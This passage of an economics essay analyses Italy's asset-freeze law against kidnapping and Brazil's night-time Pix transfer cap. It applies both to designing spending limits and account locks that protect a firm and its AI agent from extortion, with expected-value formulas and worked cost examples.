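The baseline can rise or fall in any pattern as a kidnapping goes on. The x stands for the characteristics of the case, such as the victim's occupation, and β measures how much they matter. The results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means a kidnapping is half as likely to end on a given day as an otherwise similar one, so it tends to last longer.

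Business owners and managers had a ratio of 0.44 compared with freelancers such as doctors and accountants. Detotto and colleagues attribute this to the time it takes to turn a business into cash, which means the kidnapper gains by waiting. But farmers' wealth should also be hard to sell, and their ratio was 0.99, almost no difference. Another possibility is that the business owners were richer and the kidnappers held out for more.

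The ratio for the law itself was 1.11, too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. But kidnappings had been getting longer over the decades. Allowing for that trend raised the ratio to 3.07, meaning that a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on a given day as the trend would predict. Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings took place after the law, and the result assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued.

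The later kidnappings also split into short ones that ended within days and long ones that lasted about 200 days on average. Detotto and colleagues suggest that the freeze encouraged some families to settle quickly in secret and made the rest take longer to collect the money. Their further test of whether the law made kidnappings of four days or fewer more common adds no real support. They reported a significant effect, but the estimate is about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which is effectively zero, and its standard error is far larger.

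The study also left out 28 hostages who died, about one in six of the total. Excluding them could make a harmful freeze look helpful. Suppose that five hostages come home after 20 days and five after 150, an average of 85 days. If a freeze stops two families in the second group from paying and the kidnappers kill those hostages, the survivors' average falls to 69 days, although nobody has come home sooner. A model that counted death as a separate way for a kidnapping to end could reveal this harm.

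There is no clear sign that freezing payers' funds led to more hostage deaths. In Barbieri and Mete's national data, 79 of the 654 kidnappings ended in the victim's death, and the death rate changed little over time apart from a brief rise in 1989. But Sardinian gangs' hostages died more often than others, and few kidnappings took place anywhere in Italy after 1991. Other laws affected death rates. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, which left kidnappers with less extra punishment to fear for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalty for murder.

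### Brazil's cap on night-time transfers

Brazil's limit applied to ordinary bank customers before anyone had threatened them. Pix, the country's instant payment system, began in November 2020 and let people send money from their phones at any hour. Criminals increasingly forced victims to make transfers. From October 2021, the central bank capped transfers between individuals at R$1,000 from 8 pm to 6 am. Customers could ask for a higher limit, but it took effect only after a delay.

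The waiting period prevents a robber from getting around the cap by making the victim raise the limit on the spot. A robber who seizes someone at 9 pm and wants more than R$1,000 may have to hold that person until the cap lifts at 6 am. Holding a hostage for nine hours requires a hiding place and carries a greater risk of arrest than a robbery that takes minutes. The cap should therefore deter robbers working alone more than gangs that can guard a hostage overnight. Express kidnappers who already time cash withdrawals around midnight would probably adapt to the 6 am limit too.

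These are predictions from theory. No published before-and-after figures appear to isolate the cap's effect on forced transfers. A fall in the total could also come from better policing or from victims reporting fewer crimes. Comparing forced transfers at night with those during the day, when the cap does not apply, would be more informative. If the night-time number fell and the daytime number rose by as much, robbers would only have moved their crimes to the daytime.

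### How an agent's cap differs from these limits

| | Agent's cap | Italian freeze | Brazilian cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose money it covers** | Only what the agent can spend | The victim's and the household's, and sometimes other people's | Each customer's own account, at night |
| **Who imposes it** | The principal | A judge, as the law requires | The central bank |
| **Who can lift it** | The principal, often within a minute | A judge | The customer, after a wait |
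| **Whether it is public** | Usually not | The law is public | Yes, and the standard limit is the same for everyone |
| **Who else can pay** | The principal | Friends in secret, or possibly the state | Friends and relatives, within their own limits |

The first row is the most important. A spending cap on an agent is like a law that freezes the cash in a hostage's wallet but still lets the family pay.

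The limits also differ in who suffers when payment is refused. An Italian judge who kept a family's money frozen did not lose a relative, so a kidnapper had little hope of frightening the judge into releasing it. If the firm locks its own accounts but the director can unlock them, the director is also the person who most wants the threat to end.

The Brazilian cap has an advantage because it is the same for everyone. A robber can expect a limit without investigating the victim, whereas a seller who meets an agent has to guess whether it has one. If banks applied a standard delay to every company's unusual payments, threateners would learn to expect it, and no firm would have to prove it had one.

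### Locking the firm's own accounts

To make its agent's limit work like a freeze, the firm has to reduce what anyone would pay on its behalf. Let U be the most that the firm, its owners, its insurer and anyone else could raise before the threat runs out. A threat against the director is then worth

**q × min(D, U) − t − (1 − q) × x × k**

This is the earlier formula with the payment capped at U. As before, q is the chance of being paid, t is the cost of trying, and the last term is the expected cost of carrying out a refused threat. With the earlier figures, the threat loses money if U is below about $8,000.

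Suppose the firm has its bank hold every unusual payment above $5,000 until an outside trustee approves it. If the trustee always refuses to pay extortionists and the firm can't get money elsewhere, the seller can collect at most $5,000 and loses about $60 on average by making the threat. But if the firm's owner would lend the firm $10,000 from a personal account, the seller again gains about $40 on average.

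The rule therefore has to cover the firm's cards, credit lines and any new accounts, and the total it can pay in smaller amounts. The firm would also have to give up insurance that reimburses ransoms, and its owners would have to agree not to use their own money. The owners' promise is the weakest part, because a firm can't make it a crime to help with a ransom, and even Italy, which did, exempted close relatives.

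A delay alone would not stop this seller, who can set a later deadline, as Sardinian kidnappers may have waited for business owners to raise money. The firm also needs a second signatory who will refuse and has their own reasons not to renegotiate.

The lock should also be in place all the time. A freeze that began only when the authorities learned of a kidnapping gave families a reason to hide it and pay quickly. A director who wanted to pay would have the same reason to hide a threat if reporting it to the firm's security staff locked the accounts. The firm could also copy the Brazilian waiting period, so that any increase in a limit takes a week while a reduction takes effect immediately.

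Routine payments have to go through without the trustee, so the seller, an established supplier, could hide the extortion payment in its usual invoices. To prevent this, the bank could allow each supplier only its normal monthly amount, and the trustee could ask for proof of delivery before releasing more. The lock would still cover only money, so the director could give the seller a two-year contract unless contracts above a certain value also need the trustee's signature.

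### What the lock costs

The firm pays for this protection even when nobody threatens it. Suppose 40 of its legitimate payments each year need the trustee's approval, four of those are urgent, and each urgent payment that is late costs the firm $600. If all four are late, the delays cost $2,400 a year, not counting the trustee's fee.

It also loses the chance to settle. Assume that without a lock the director would pay $900 to end each threat, and that the threatener would keep the bargain. With a lock, the firm refuses, and each remaining threat costs it $1,000 on average, because one in five leads to a leak that does $5,000 of damage. The lock is worthwhile if

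**900 × threats without the lock > 1,000 × threats with the lock + 2,400**

If the firm would otherwise face four threats a year, settling them costs $3,600. A lock that deters three of the four reduces the total to $3,400. If it deters only two, the total rises to $4,400.

The remaining threats may also be worse than average. Someone who is only bluffing for money has little reason to approach a firm that can't pay, but someone who wants revenge or can sell the records to a rival may go ahead anyway. If the one remaining threatener were certain to leak the records, the lock would cost the firm $7,400 a year, about twice as much as paying everyone.

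The firm could reduce this risk by letting the trustee pay when the harm would be severe, much as Italian judges could release money for a controlled payment. But a threatener who learned of the exception would know how severe to make the threat. A strict lock therefore suits a firm that could survive the worst a threatener might do, but it is much harder to maintain when lives are at risk. Barbieri and Mete argue that letting the best-known hostages die would have been too politically damaging even for the Italian government, which had announced an end to its dealings with kidnappers.
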